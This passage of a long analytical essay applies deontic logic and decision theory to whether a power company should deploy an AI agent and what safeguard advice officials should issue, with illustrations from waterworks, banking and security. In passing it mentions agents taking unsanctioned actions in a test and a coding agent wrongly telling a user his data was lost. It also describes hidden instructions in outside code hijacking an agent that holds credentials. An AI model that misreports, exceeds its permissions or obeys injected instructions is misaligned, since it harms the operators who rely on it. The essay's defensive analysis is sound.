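Dropping axiom D removes the formal contradiction, but the company still ought both to install the safeguards and not to install them. In these logics, one such conflict implies that everything is obligatory, including blacking out the town.

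Writing the advice on safeguards as O(*d* → *s*), "it ought to be that if the company deploys, it installs them", does not help either. The company doesn't deploy in any ideal version of events, so any statement beginning "if it deploys" is trivially true there. The duty not to deploy therefore implies both O(*d* → *s*) and O(*d* → ¬*s*), and the official who says "do not deploy" would also be committed to "if you deploy, leave the safeguards out".

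The remaining rewrite changes the rule against needless safeguards to ¬*d* → O¬*s*. The four formulas are then consistent, but they imply O(¬*d* ∧ *s*), a duty to have no agent and to install its safeguards. Logicians call this the *pragmatic oddity*.

### Ranking the outcomes

A more popular solution gives conditional duties their own symbol. O(B/A) means that B ought to hold given A. It is true if B holds in the best of the outcomes in which A holds, however bad those outcomes are compared with others. The official needs only a ranking:

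| Rank | Agent | Safeguards | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | Engineers go on switching the breakers |
| 2 | No | Yes | The same, with money wasted |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Some risk of a blackout |
| 4 | Yes | No | A much greater risk of a blackout |

The best outcome has no agent, so the company ought not to deploy. The best outcome without an agent has no safeguards, so if the company does not deploy, it ought not to add them (O(¬*s*/¬*d*)). The best outcome with an agent has safeguards, so if the company deploys, it ought to add them (O(*s*/*d*)). These obligations are all consistent with the company deploying. The contradiction does not arise, since O(*s*/*d*) and *d* do not by themselves imply the unconditional obligation O*s*.

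But if that restriction means the conditional duty never becomes an unconditional one, a company already running an agent could say that it has no actual duty to install anything. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, find that philosophers have proposed two quite different kinds of conditional operator to deal with the paradox, and that each captures only part of how "ought" works.

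One answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Decew and Greenspan, is that the plain duty arises once the condition is *settled*, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Suppose the board votes on Monday to connect the agent on Friday. On Tuesday it can still cancel, so its plain duty is to cancel. By Friday evening the agent is running, and the engineers need until Sunday to restore manual control. The deployment is settled for that weekend, so the company has a plain duty to have working safeguards. It also has a duty to disconnect the agent from the grid by Sunday night. The two duties concern different times, so the company can fulfil both. In practice, a deployment might stay settled for much longer than a weekend, since the Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude.

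However, safeguards take time to build. If the company waits until Friday, when its duty to have them becomes clear, it will be too late to order them. The company therefore needs the conditional advice while it can still cancel the deployment, which is when officials would most like to say only "do not deploy".

### From "deploy safely" to "deploy"

James Forrester published a related puzzle in 1984, the paradox of *gentle murder*. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) sets out how these rules lead to a contradiction. For the power company, the steps are:

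1. The company ought not to deploy the agent.
2. If it deploys the agent, it ought to deploy it with safeguards.
3. It deploys the agent.
4. So it ought to deploy the agent with safeguards.
5. If it deploys the agent with safeguards, it deploys the agent.
6. So it ought to deploy the agent.

The argument works because deploying with safeguards is still deploying, just as a gentle murder is still a murder. It does not depend on Chisholm's rule against needless safeguards.

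Companies make a version of this inference when they treat advice on how to use an agent, such as the Five Eyes approval rule, as permission to use one. Nobody would read "if you must murder him, do it gently" as permission to murder, because nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong. Advice on agents is easier to read as permission because people disagree about whether to use them.

Robinson, in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"* (2010), lists what the contradiction requires: the two rules, standard deontic logic, a principle for deriving the duty to murder gently, and the fact that Smith commits the murder. Philosophers have tried to block the argument at several of these points.

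The argument fails at step 4 under the ranking in the previous table. Outcomes with safeguards are the best of those with an agent, but that does not make them better than having no agent. The official can therefore keep both rules unchanged.

One can also accept step 4 and reject step 6. The move between them relies on *closure*, the principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it implies. Kiesewetter, in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, points out that closure leads to Ross's paradox. If you ought to send a letter, it follows that you ought to send it or burn it. Many philosophers reject closure for this reason, but they then need another way to explain sensible inferences, such as that a company that ought to test its monitor and its stop switch ought to test its stop switch.

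A third group treats the deployment as a fact and applies the duty only to how the company carries it out. Forrester thought the adverb "gently" ruled out this kind of solution, but it seems quite natural for an AI agent. An official can say that an existing connection ought to reach no more than ten breakers without implying that the connection ought to exist.

Chingoma and Meyer, in *Defeasibility applied to Forrester's paradox*, use *defeasible* reasoning, in which people can withdraw a conclusion when they learn of an exception. This approach may blur the difference between an exception and a breach. When the company deploys, it breaks the rule against deploying rather than discovering that the rule never applied to it. The ranking keeps that difference clear and requires no change in how officials write, so it is the best of the four for this purpose.

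### What the company cannot do and what it will not do

Most philosophers accept that *ought implies can*, meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. If the engineers cannot restore manual control before Sunday, the company has no duty to have it on Saturday, though it may be to blame for getting into that position. But a company that will deploy may still be able not to, so predicting that it will deploy does not show that the principle applies. People who consider "do not deploy" unrealistic sometimes argue as if the principle supported them, though their evidence is mostly that organisations will deploy.

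The political philosopher David Estlund argues that people's unwillingness to meet a moral standard does not refute the standard, even if that unwillingness is widespread and predictable. Otherwise a selfish person would have fewer duties than a generous one. Kiesewetter agrees that "mere reluctance" does not free anyone from an obligation. A board that votes to ignore its duty to the town still has that duty, because it can vote again.

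Many obstacles fall somewhere between inability and unwillingness. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) separates hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, which make an outcome impossible, from soft constraints, such as money, culture and institutions, which make an attempt to achieve it less likely to succeed. The power company's shortage of engineers is a soft constraint. The company could raise pay, train technicians or borrow staff from a neighbouring utility, and if it has tried none of these, it has little evidence that it can't run the grid without an agent.

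The board could choose not to run the agent but will not, and the engineer who has to keep it running cannot make that choice. The UAE Cabinet's decision binds a security engineer in a ministry in the same way. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) concludes from the puzzle that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one, not on a perfect world. The engineer can get to a world where the agent has a stop switch, while the board can also get to one without an agent.

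### Professor Procrastinate

Unwillingness may still affect a duty less directly. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses a professor who is asked for work that she could do well but would not do. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student wants Professor Procrastinate's comments on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes them, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If she agrees and never writes them, the student gets no job. She could write the comments, but if she agreed to, she never would.

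*Actualists* hold that what she ought to do depends partly on what she would do, so she ought to decline. *Possibilists* hold that it depends only on what she could do, so she ought to agree and then write the comments.

The power company fits this pattern only if its options are ranked differently. Suppose that an agent with well-maintained safeguards would be better than no agent, because it restores power faster after storms, and that an agent with neglected safeguards would be the worst option. Many defenders of mitigation believe something like this. Suppose also that the company would install good safeguards and then neglect them. After a year, nobody would test the stop switch, and the engineer would approve every command without reading it. An actualist would tell this company not to deploy, even though the town would benefit from an agent whose safeguards were maintained.

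Suppose that, compared with having no agent, an agent with working safeguards is worth £10 million a year to the public and one with neglected safeguards costs the public £90 million. If *p* is the probability that the company keeps the safeguards working, the expected annual benefit in millions of pounds is 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. If *p* is 0.8, the expected harm is £10 million a year.

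Predictions about behaviour can therefore support either side. People who say that organisations will deploy regardless are using a forecast to argue for advice on safeguards. If forecasts count, so does the forecast that many of those organisations will neglect the safeguards, which is a reason not to deploy. There is some reason to take it seriously, since US federal agencies left out some of the required information about safeguards for most of their high-impact AI uses. The AI Now Institute thinks that using no agent is the best option in these settings anyway. If that is right, actualists and possibilists agree that the company should stay out, and the likely neglect of safeguards strengthens the case.

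### The possibilist reply

Possibilists object that actualism excuses people too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student just because she is unreliable, and the power company would escape a duty to give the town a better service because it is careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could easily kill nobody. By the same reasoning, if the power company would respond to a ban on agents at its substations by giving an agent control of the entire grid, it ought to use one at the substations. A company could then gain permission to use an agent just because it would otherwise do something worse.

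Jackson and Pargetter soften this result by letting the answer depend on the question. Procrastinate ought to decline if the only options are agreeing and declining, but she ought to agree and write the comments if the options are everything she could do over the coming weeks. She cannot do both, but she can still avoid doing wrong. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation that if she agreed and did write the comments, it would be false that she would not write them, so she would have had no duty to decline. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) points out that judging the options and choosing which options to compare are separate problems. So "Should the company connect the agent on Friday?" and "How should the company run its grid for the next ten years?" might get different answers.

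Possibilists have a problem too. They think the careless company ought to run a well-guarded agent, which requires connecting it, so they must also think the company ought to connect it. But if the company does so and then, as everyone expects, fails to guard the agent well, the town gets the worst outcome.

Kiesewetter tries to keep the possibilist position without this problem. In his main example, taken from John Broome, you ought to see your doctor and need a day off work to do so, but if you took the day off you would stay at home and worry. He thinks you ought to take the day off and go, and also that you ought to make sure that *if you won't go, you don't take the day off*. Likewise, the power company ought to make sure that if it won't maintain the safeguards, it does not deploy. It can comply by maintaining them or by not deploying. It does not follow that it has a duty not to deploy,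 because it could still maintain the safeguards.

White's *Transmission Failures* (2016) argues that Kiesewetter's defence fails. One of its objections is that the combined duty follows automatically from the duty to see the doctor, since anyone who goes makes the "if you won't go" part false. The harm of a wasted day off then plays no role in the duty, although it seems to be the whole point. Kiesewetter replies that this objection relies on closure, which actualists themselves must reject. He adds that even if the combined duty does follow automatically, the harm explains why it is more important than the duty to see the doctor. This second reply seems reasonable for the power company too, since running an agent with a broken stop switch is a much worse failure than depriving the town of faster repairs.

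For an organisation, *securitism*, a view between the two, may be the most useful. Securitists count an option only if the person can secure it now by forming the right intentions and attitudes. Today's board can't secure good behaviour by the board of 2030 just by intending it. But it could give an outside inspector control of an automatic switch that disconnects the agent unless someone has tested the safeguards within the past month. If the company then neglected the tests, the town would have no agent instead of a dangerous one. Under strict possibilism, the board has less reason to install the switch, because the company could test the safeguards every month without it.

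### What an adviser should say

The company's future behaviour is partly up to the company but not up to the official, so the same fact can change the official's duty without changing the company's. Actualists have used this point to argue that Procrastinate ought to decline, because a friend who knows her well ought to advise her to decline.

Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that an adviser's duty is to give whatever advice works out best, and that this advice is sometimes false. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

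Feldman's reply works well for one child and one adult, but public guidance has thousands of readers. If officials wanted to reach utilities that would deploy agents anyway, they could say that agents were acceptable on the grid as long as an engineer approved each command. But this would mislead the utilities that would have taken "do not deploy" seriously, and officials might lose readers' trust once their real view came out.

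A fallback recommendation avoids this problem. "Do not deploy, but if you do, install these safeguards" holds whether or not a company deploys, so the official doesn't have to guess which kind of company is reading. It still might not be the most effective advice, because mentioning safeguards could weaken the recommendation not to deploy. The trials of sex education that taught both abstinence and condom use found no sign that the second message weakened the first, though a power company is a very different audience.

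An adviser can also say less without saying anything false. A consultant whose client has already signed a contract for an AI agent can spend the meeting on safeguards without implying that signing was wise. The consultant's answer is still no if the client asks whether the company should have the agent at all.

### The theory of the second best

Even when everyone agrees that the company should make the best of a bad decision, it is not obvious what "the best" includes. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). In a standard economic model, the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once. They proved that if one condition cannot be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best option. An outcome that meets more of the conditions can be worse than one that meets fewer. In a common textbook illustration,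 a monopoly pollutes a river. Breaking it up would remove one flaw in the market, but the new competitors might produce more and so pollute more.

The power company faces a similar problem. On a grid without an agent, an engineer's command should take effect immediately because a delay could let a fault spread. Once an agent sends the commands, a thirty-second delay may be worthwhile because it gives someone time to cancel a bad one. A company that kept immediate switching because experts recommend it for well-run grids would be applying that advice outside the conditions that justified it. Chisholm's example has the same structure. A company without an agent is right to spend nothing on safeguards for one, but it would be reckless to deploy an agent and still spend nothing.

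Safeguards can interact in this way too. An approval screen is useful when the engineer also has an independent display of the grid. Without that display, the engineer sees only the agent's reasons for opening a breaker, and the screen may do harm if managers use it to justify removing the second engineer who used to check switching plans.

But the theorem shows only that the best rules may change when something goes wrong, not which rules change or in what direction. It gives no general reason to expect safeguards to backfire, so anyone who thinks a particular safeguard would backfire must explain how. A limit of ten breakers, for instance, reduces the possible damage whatever else the company does.

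The theorem also assumes an obstacle that the decision maker can't remove. The board's stubbornness is such an obstacle for the official who can only publish advice, but not for the board itself. A regulator who can withdraw the company's licence may be able to remove it.

Lipsey and Lancaster were maximising a single measure of welfare. Davidovic's argument that human judgement must help to explain a killing does not obviously fit their framework, because she does not treat judgement as a quantity an army can trade for accuracy.

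### Coherent, incomplete and incoherent advice

The table sorts what an official might say to the power company.

| Advice | Assessment |
| --- | --- |
| "Do not deploy. If you deploy anyway, install these safeguards." | Coherent |
| "Do not deploy." | Coherent, but incomplete for a company that deploys |
| "If you deploy, install these safeguards." | Coherent, but leaves open whether to deploy |
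| "Do not deploy, and install the agent's safeguards." | Possible to follow, but pointless |
| "Do not deploy, and deploy with safeguards." | Incoherent if both parts are unconditional |
| "You will deploy anyway, so you may." | A mistaken inference from what the company will do |

"Do not deploy" is therefore coherent even when the official is certain that the company will ignore it, because a rule can make sense even if someone intends to break it. Its weakness is that it gives no guidance on what to do next to a company that has deployed anyway, and the company might conclude that all kinds of deployment are equally bad.

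Kiesewetter holds that it is irrational to believe you ought to do something and not intend to do it. On this view, a board that believed both halves of the unconditional advice "do not deploy, and deploy with safeguards" would have to intend two things it knows to be incompatible, or fail to intend something it believes it ought to do. The advice would be worse than unhelpful, because believing it would make the board irrational. White objects that people in these cases face such conflicts because they are already irrational, since they won't do what they think they should. Jackson and Pargetter would accept both halves as answers to different questions, but a board would need to know which question each half answers, and a bare list of recommendations does not include that information. The Five Eyes guidance leaves out the "if" between its low-risk limit and its approval rule.

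There can also be more than one "if". Michael McKinsey proposed in 1979 that duties come in ranks. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben has three buttons. If he presses none, nobody dies. The first button kills one person, the second kills two, and the third kills three. If Ben presses the third, he breaks three duties: to press nothing, failing that to press the first button, and failing that to press the second. If he presses the second, he breaks only the first two.

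Officials could write advice to the power company in the same form. The company should keep the agent out of grid operations. If it won't, it should let the agent only recommend switching plans, which engineers check and carry out. If it insists on letting the agent send commands, it should limit them to a few breakers that feed no hospitals, and add a delay and a stop switch. A company that ignored the first two recommendations would still have a reason to follow the third.

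## When each recommendation is reasonable

A power company decides whether to use an agent for a particular task, and it can examine its own equipment and staff. An official who writes guidance for every power company decides only what to recommend, and has to estimate how many companies will ignore the recommendation. They therefore need different tests, and it can be right for the company not to use an agent and also right for the official to publish advice on safeguards.

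### Comparing the agent with the alternatives

A deployer should compare the agent with the best available alternative, which may not be the present process. Suppose an agent that orders spare parts would save the power company £100,000 a year compared with ordering by hand, but ordinary stock software would save £80,000. The agent's extra saving is only £20,000 a year, so the company should buy the software if the agent's failures would cost over £20,000 a year more than the software's. It should also consider dropping the task.

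CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A company that compares an agent with its engineers today and chooses the agent may find in three years that the engineers can no longer do the job. The company's budget for the agent should therefore include regular practice without it.

The deployer also has to know which safeguards it would use, because they determine the residual risk. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, advises deployers to identify the controls that fit a system before deciding whether to deploy it. The deployer also chooses how much autonomy to give the agent, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats as a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities. A company can therefore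 compare versions of one agent, such as one that only recommends and one that acts alone, and may find that only the less autonomous version is better than the alternative.

### Conditions that are enough to stay out

In a high-stakes setting, some conditions are enough on their own to justify not deploying an agent. Others count against deployment, but a large benefit or a good safeguard could outweigh them.

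| Condition | Enough alone? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safer alternative does the job about as well | Yes | The agent adds risk and almost no benefit |
| A plausible failure would be disastrous, and nothing outside the model prevents it | Yes, unless the alternative is as dangerous | The only protection is the model's own behaviour |
| The deployer cannot monitor or stop the agent | Yes | A small failure can continue until it becomes a large one |
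| A person has to make the decision for moral or legal reasons | Yes | A more reliable agent still takes the decision away from people |
| The agent reads untrusted data | No | The harm depends on what a hijacked agent could do |
| Nobody can undo the action | No | The action may be trivial, such as sending a routine email |
| Nobody can check the action in time | No | A fixed limit may still contain the damage |
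| Other people bear the harm | No | The harm may be small, but the deployer must count it in full |
| The benefit is uncertain | No | A sealed trial may measure it |

The conditions in the lower part of the table can combine. If an agent reads strangers' messages and can take severe, irreversible actions faster than anyone can check them, the only protection is the model itself, which is reason enough not to deploy the agent.

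A trial of an agent can't come close to showing that disasters are as rare as they need to be in aviation. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If an agent completes 3,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, the company deploying it can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. At a rate just below that, an agent that switches breakers 3,000 times a year would still cause almost three serious failures a year. The calculation also assumes that nobody is attacking the agent. To make a stronger safety claim, the company needs a limit that works whatever the model does, such as an interlock that physically prevents a dangerous switching sequence.

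The exception for dangerous alternatives matters in emergencies. If the current process is also likely to end in disaster, keeping the agent out does not remove the danger, and the company has to compare the two risks as well as it can.

### Recoverability as the limit on autonomy

Some people would base this decision mostly on whether anyone can undo what the agent does. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues that recoverability should determine how much autonomy companies give their agents. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which an agent may act on its own only if the action is reversible in less than five minutes.

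*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of AI in software security, explains the appeal of this approach. It limits an action's autonomy according to five properties: how severe a mistake would be, how easily someone could undo it, whether a competent person has time to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. It treats reversibility as the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". If an agent wrongly blocks a customer's internet address for ten minutes, for example, the company can estimate the cost and budget for such mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners also advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

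Undoing an action is harder than it sounds, however. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone must have recorded it in full, the person or organisation the agent acts for must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A leaked password fails the third requirement because the outsider still knows it. A bank transfer often fails the second because the sender needs the receiving bank to cooperate. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) reports a similar warning about transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems.

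Restoring the earlier state can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they erased changes a colleague had made after the agent's edit. When they removed a table the agent had added to a database, they also deleted a row someone else had since put in it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so nobody would have noticed the missing row.

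Even people who study reversibility disagree about which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help sort 536 agent tools into five classes of reversibility. Sufi later rated 148 of them again, and agreed with the original class for 75 but put 67 in a less reversible one. Most of the new ratings were also AI suggestions that Sufi approved, so they are weak evidence of how often independent experts would disagree. But they do suggest that a company cannot rely on a ready-made list of reversible actions.

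The incidents at the start of the Business Times article do not support its proposal well. One is the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI could not have reversed with its own undo button because the affected systems belonged to someone else.

The five-minute rule is both too strict and too lenient. Nobody can unsend an email, so the rule would stop an agent from sending even a harmless one by itself. Of the 203 tools that Waghmare and Sufi did not put in the safest class, 115 were in the least reversible class, so the rule would remove much of what agents can do. But it might allow an agent to cut off a hospital's power for four minutes. The rule also limits the time a repair takes, but not the time people take to notice the problem. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, about three days passed between the agents' first unsanctioned actions and the alarm.

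Staff also have to know that recovery is possible. According to IT Brew, Replit's coding agent wrongly told a user he could not restore his lost data, and the company later had the agent consult its documentation.

Recoverability is more useful as a limit on autonomy. An agent should not act alone if a plausible mistake would be both serious and hard to undo. If the mistake would be easy to undo, the deployer still has to consider how much harm it could do in the meantime and who would notice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. An engineer's approval, for example, would not make a disastrous command any easier to undo.

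### The adviser's calculation

An official who thinks organisations should not deploy must decide whether to add advice on safeguards. Let *q* be the share of organisations that deploy when the official says only "do not deploy", and *q′* the share that deploy when the official also explains the safeguards. Let *L* be the net harm of a deployment without safeguards and *l* the net harm of one with them. Net harm is the harm to everyone affected minus the benefits, compared with the best alternative.

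The average harm per organisation is *qL* if the official says only "do not", and *q′l* if the official adds the safeguards. If *L* and *l* are both positive, adding the safeguards lowers the average harm when *q′* is less than *qL*/*l*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *l* is 80, and 60 per cent of organisations deploy when the official says only "do not". The limit is 60% × 100/80, or 75 per cent, so the advice helps unless deployment rises above that. If better safeguards reduce *l* to 40, the limit is 150 per cent, and the advice always helps because deployment can't exceed 100 per cent.

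| Share that deploys when told only "do not" | Limit if *l* = 80 | Limit if *l* = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 75% | None |
| 30% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 25% |

Advice on safeguards reduces total harm, even if it leads every organisation to deploy, as long as the safeguards remove a larger share of the harm than the share of organisations that would have obeyed a "do not deploy" warning. The safeguards must remove more than 40 per cent of the harm if 60 per cent of organisations would deploy despite the warning, and more than 90 per cent if only 10 per cent would. An official whose warnings work well therefore has more reason to be careful about adding safeguard advice to them.

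These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured *q* or *q′* for agents. If advice on safeguards did not encourage deployment, just as advice on condoms did not encourage sex in the abstinence-plus trials, *q′* would be no higher than *q*, and any safeguard that reduced harm would be worth explaining.

Another assumption in the model is that every deployer who hears the advice adopts the safeguards, and that nobody else does. Suppose only half adopt them when *L* is 100 and *l* is 40. The average harm of a deployment is then 70, and with *q* at 60 per cent, the limit is about 86 per cent instead of "none". With these values, the advice is certain to help only if more than two-thirds of deployers adopt the safeguards.

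The model also treats all organisations alike. The organisations attracted by the advice may be unusually careful, since they waited for safeguards, or they may be small companies with nobody to maintain those safeguards. Some deployers may also use the safeguards as a reason to give the agent a more dangerous job, which would increase *l*. The model also adds up harm as if each deployment were separate. If one hidden instruction worked against fifty utilities on the same day, the result could be much worse than fifty failures spread over ten years, because neighbouring utilities could not help each other.

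If *l* is negative, a deployment with safeguards does more good than harm. Adding the advice then always helps as long as *L* is positive, and the official should want more organisations to deploy with safeguards. The official should therefore tell those organisations "do not deploy without these safeguards" rather than "do not deploy".

Incomplete uptake matters here too. If *L* is 100 and *l* is −20, deployments do more good than harm on average only if more than five-sixths of deployers use the safeguards. Because *l* is an average, it can also be negative even when some people lose, as when a company gains £2 million from an agent that costs its neighbours £1 million. The model also leaves out arguments that are not about the amount of harm, such as Davidovic's.

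### Illustration 1: changing settings at a waterworks

Suppose an agent at a waterworks sets the chlorine dose using sensor readings and contractors' reports. Controllers already adjust the dose by fixed rules, so the agent's main benefit might be a smaller chemical bill. An operator can restore the old setting in seconds, but that doesn't help people who have already drunk the water. The waterworks should not deploy this agent, because the controllers are safer and do the job about as well. The dose also affects physical safety, so CISA's warning against letting LLMs make safety decisions applies.

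A separate device that kept the dose within safe limits, whatever the agent requested, would make the worst outcome much less severe, but the waterworks would still have little reason to replace its controllers. A plant whose river water varies too much for fixed rules to work well would have a better case for an agent, but it could start with one that only recommends a dose. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* does not settle such cases, because it covers software security and leaves systems that control physical processes for separate treatment.

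Some waterworks may get AI without deciding to use it. CISA and its partners report that suppliers increasingly build AI into control equipment, and they advise operators to negotiate contracts that specify when the operator can disable it. A waterworks that has decided not to deploy AI therefore needs to check whether the equipment it buys contains any.

Suppose only 10 per cent of waterworks would let an agent set the dose if the official advised against it. Safeguards would then have to remove more than 90 per cent of the harm to be certain to help. An independent limit on the dose might do that, but a filter for hidden instructions probably would not. The official could avoid most of this problem by giving the detailed advice privately to waterworks that already use agents, so that it encourages few others to start.

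### Illustration 2: reviewing outside code with a bank's credentials

A bank's agent checks outside code for flaws while holding the credentials for the bank's own systems. Milanov and Khlaaf's attack shows how a stranger's code can take over such an agent. The bank could replace stolen credentials, but it could not take back customer records the attacker had copied.

The best alternative is to run the same agent in a sealed environment without the credentials. Reading code doesn't require access to customers' accounts, so the bank would keep nearly all the benefit. It should reject the version with credentials even if tests suggest that attacks rarely succeed. A hidden instruction could still make the sealed agent overlook a flaw, so the bank should also keep its other checks.

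The bank might prefer to leave the credentials in place and require approval before the agent sends anything out. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule of this kind on recorded runs of an older model. Once the agent had read data, the rule required approval for any action that could send data to an unapproved destination. It would have required approval for the attacker's action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separated reading from writing. It needed nine more approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a request to a web page as a possible leak. But the person reviewing the action may still approve the attack. If the agent has no credentials, the bank doesn't need to rely on that person to protect them.

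If the sealed agent finds more flaws than it causes people to miss, *l* is negative, and the official should say "never give credentials to an agent that reads outside code". The AI Now Institute's rule against combining untrusted data with such access leads to the same result. Its broader advice to keep agents out of cyber defence would also exclude the sealed agent, so the bank would lose the benefit.

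### Illustration 3: drafting maintenance orders from exported data

Suppose the power company exports equipment readings to its office network, where an agent drafts maintenance orders. The agent cannot send anything back to the plant, and a planner has several days to check each draft. A bad draft wastes some time, but it could be more serious if the agent fails to draft a needed order and a generator then fails.

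The company can limit that danger by keeping its fixed inspection schedule and letting the agent add jobs or bring them forward, but never cancel or delay them. If the agent misses a warning, the company is then in about the same position as it would have been without an agent. CISA and its partners also suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a machine's vibration or temperature.

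With these limits, deployment is reasonable if the agent does better than an ordinary predictive model. The company should also consider where the exported data goes. CISA and its partners describe network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety information as highly valuable to attackers. If the company sends these to an outside supplier that leaks them, it cannot undo the disclosure, even though the agent never controlled a machine. The company could run the model on its own premises or export only the readings.

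A ban on agents in critical infrastructure would forbid this use for little gain in safety. An official who expects *l* to be negative should describe the safe arrangement and warn against extending it. After a year of good drafts, the company may be tempted to let the agent issue orders automatically. It should repeat the comparison before doing so, because the planner's check was part of what made the agent safe.

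### Illustration 4: helping an understaffed security team during an attack

When two analysts at the power company face an intruder at three in the morning, an agent could block internet addresses and disconnect infected computers for them. The AI Now Institute discourages even restricted agents when people have to approve actions under time pressure. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote in a July statement on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. But it also wanted approval before riskier actions and ways to interrupt or reverse what agents do.

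The institute is right that tired analysts may approve requests without reading them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that someone accountable should decide in advance which actions the agent may take quickly, and that those actions should be quick to reverse. For instance, the agent might block an address for one hour. A block that expires on its own is especially useful to a small team because nobody has to remember to remove it.

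The proposal's rules do not clearly settle whether an agent may block an address during an attack. They allow an agent to act within set limits when the action is easy to undo and there is no time for review, but restrict it to giving advice when an adversary can influence its inputs and no independent check exists. Blocking an address can meet both sets of conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists temporary blocks among the actions an agent may take, but the rule itself gives no reason why that permission should override the restriction.

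The company can resolve this by choosing which actions to permit. An attacker who writes false entries in the logs might trick the agent into blocking a customer for an hour, and the company can probably tolerate that. It should not let the same agent disconnect a computer that plant operators need, even briefly. Before it lets the agent disconnect other computers, the company should test that they can be restored automatically, and it should require approval for disconnecting any that can't.

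The analysts' best alternative may be an outside incident-response company or fixed software that blocks known patterns. If these are too slow or miss too much, using an agent prepared and tested before the attack is reasonable. Connecting a new agent with broad access during the attack would be unreasonable because the analysts would have no time to find out what it can reach.

Fallback advice is probably most valuable here. If 90 per cent of teams in this position would use an agent whatever officials said, safeguards that remove just over 10 per cent of the harm would be worth explaining, even if the advice led every other team to use one too. Officials should publish the advice well before an attack, since nobody will read it during one.

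### When someone can enforce the answer

A regulator can change *q* directly. Suppose 5 per cent of utilities would secretly break a ban and use agents without safeguards. With *L* at 100, the average harm is 5. Under licensing, 70 per cent might deploy, with inspectors making sure they all use the safeguards. If *l* is 40, the average harm is 28 and the ban is better. If the safeguards reduce *l* to 5, the average falls to 3.5 and licensing is better.

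The ban may do worse than this comparison suggests, because a company that hides its agent cannot ask for help with safeguards and has a reason to conceal accidents. Licensing may also do worse if there are too few inspectors to check more than paperwork. But full uptake of the safeguards is much more plausible under enforcement than under voluntary advice, so a regulator can more safely permit uses where *l* is negative.

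A regulator could prohibit agents at the waterworks from setting the chlorine dose but still allow them to recommend one. It could forbid banks from giving credentials to any agent that reads outside code. For the maintenance agent, a rule against canceling inspections might be enough. The security team could be required to show that it has tested its stop switch and its way of restoring disconnected computers.

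A regulator can also require safeguards that no single deployer could put in place. Reid and colleagues find that when agents from different organisations interact, controls increasingly depend on shared rules and public infrastructure. For example, a utility that cannot verify a supplier's agent can only refuse to deal with it, but a regulator could require every such agent to identify itself and its owner.

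A supplier can enforce limits through its product, for example by leaving out any tool that changes a chlorine dose. It can also refuse to sell, but the customer may then turn to a rival, as the Pentagon did. Suppose the supplier's agent would cause a net harm of 40 and a rival's would cause 100. Refusing reduces the expected harm only if fewer than 40 per cent of refused customers go to the rival. Suppliers should be wary of the argument that a rival would sell anyway, since each of them can use it to justify selling.
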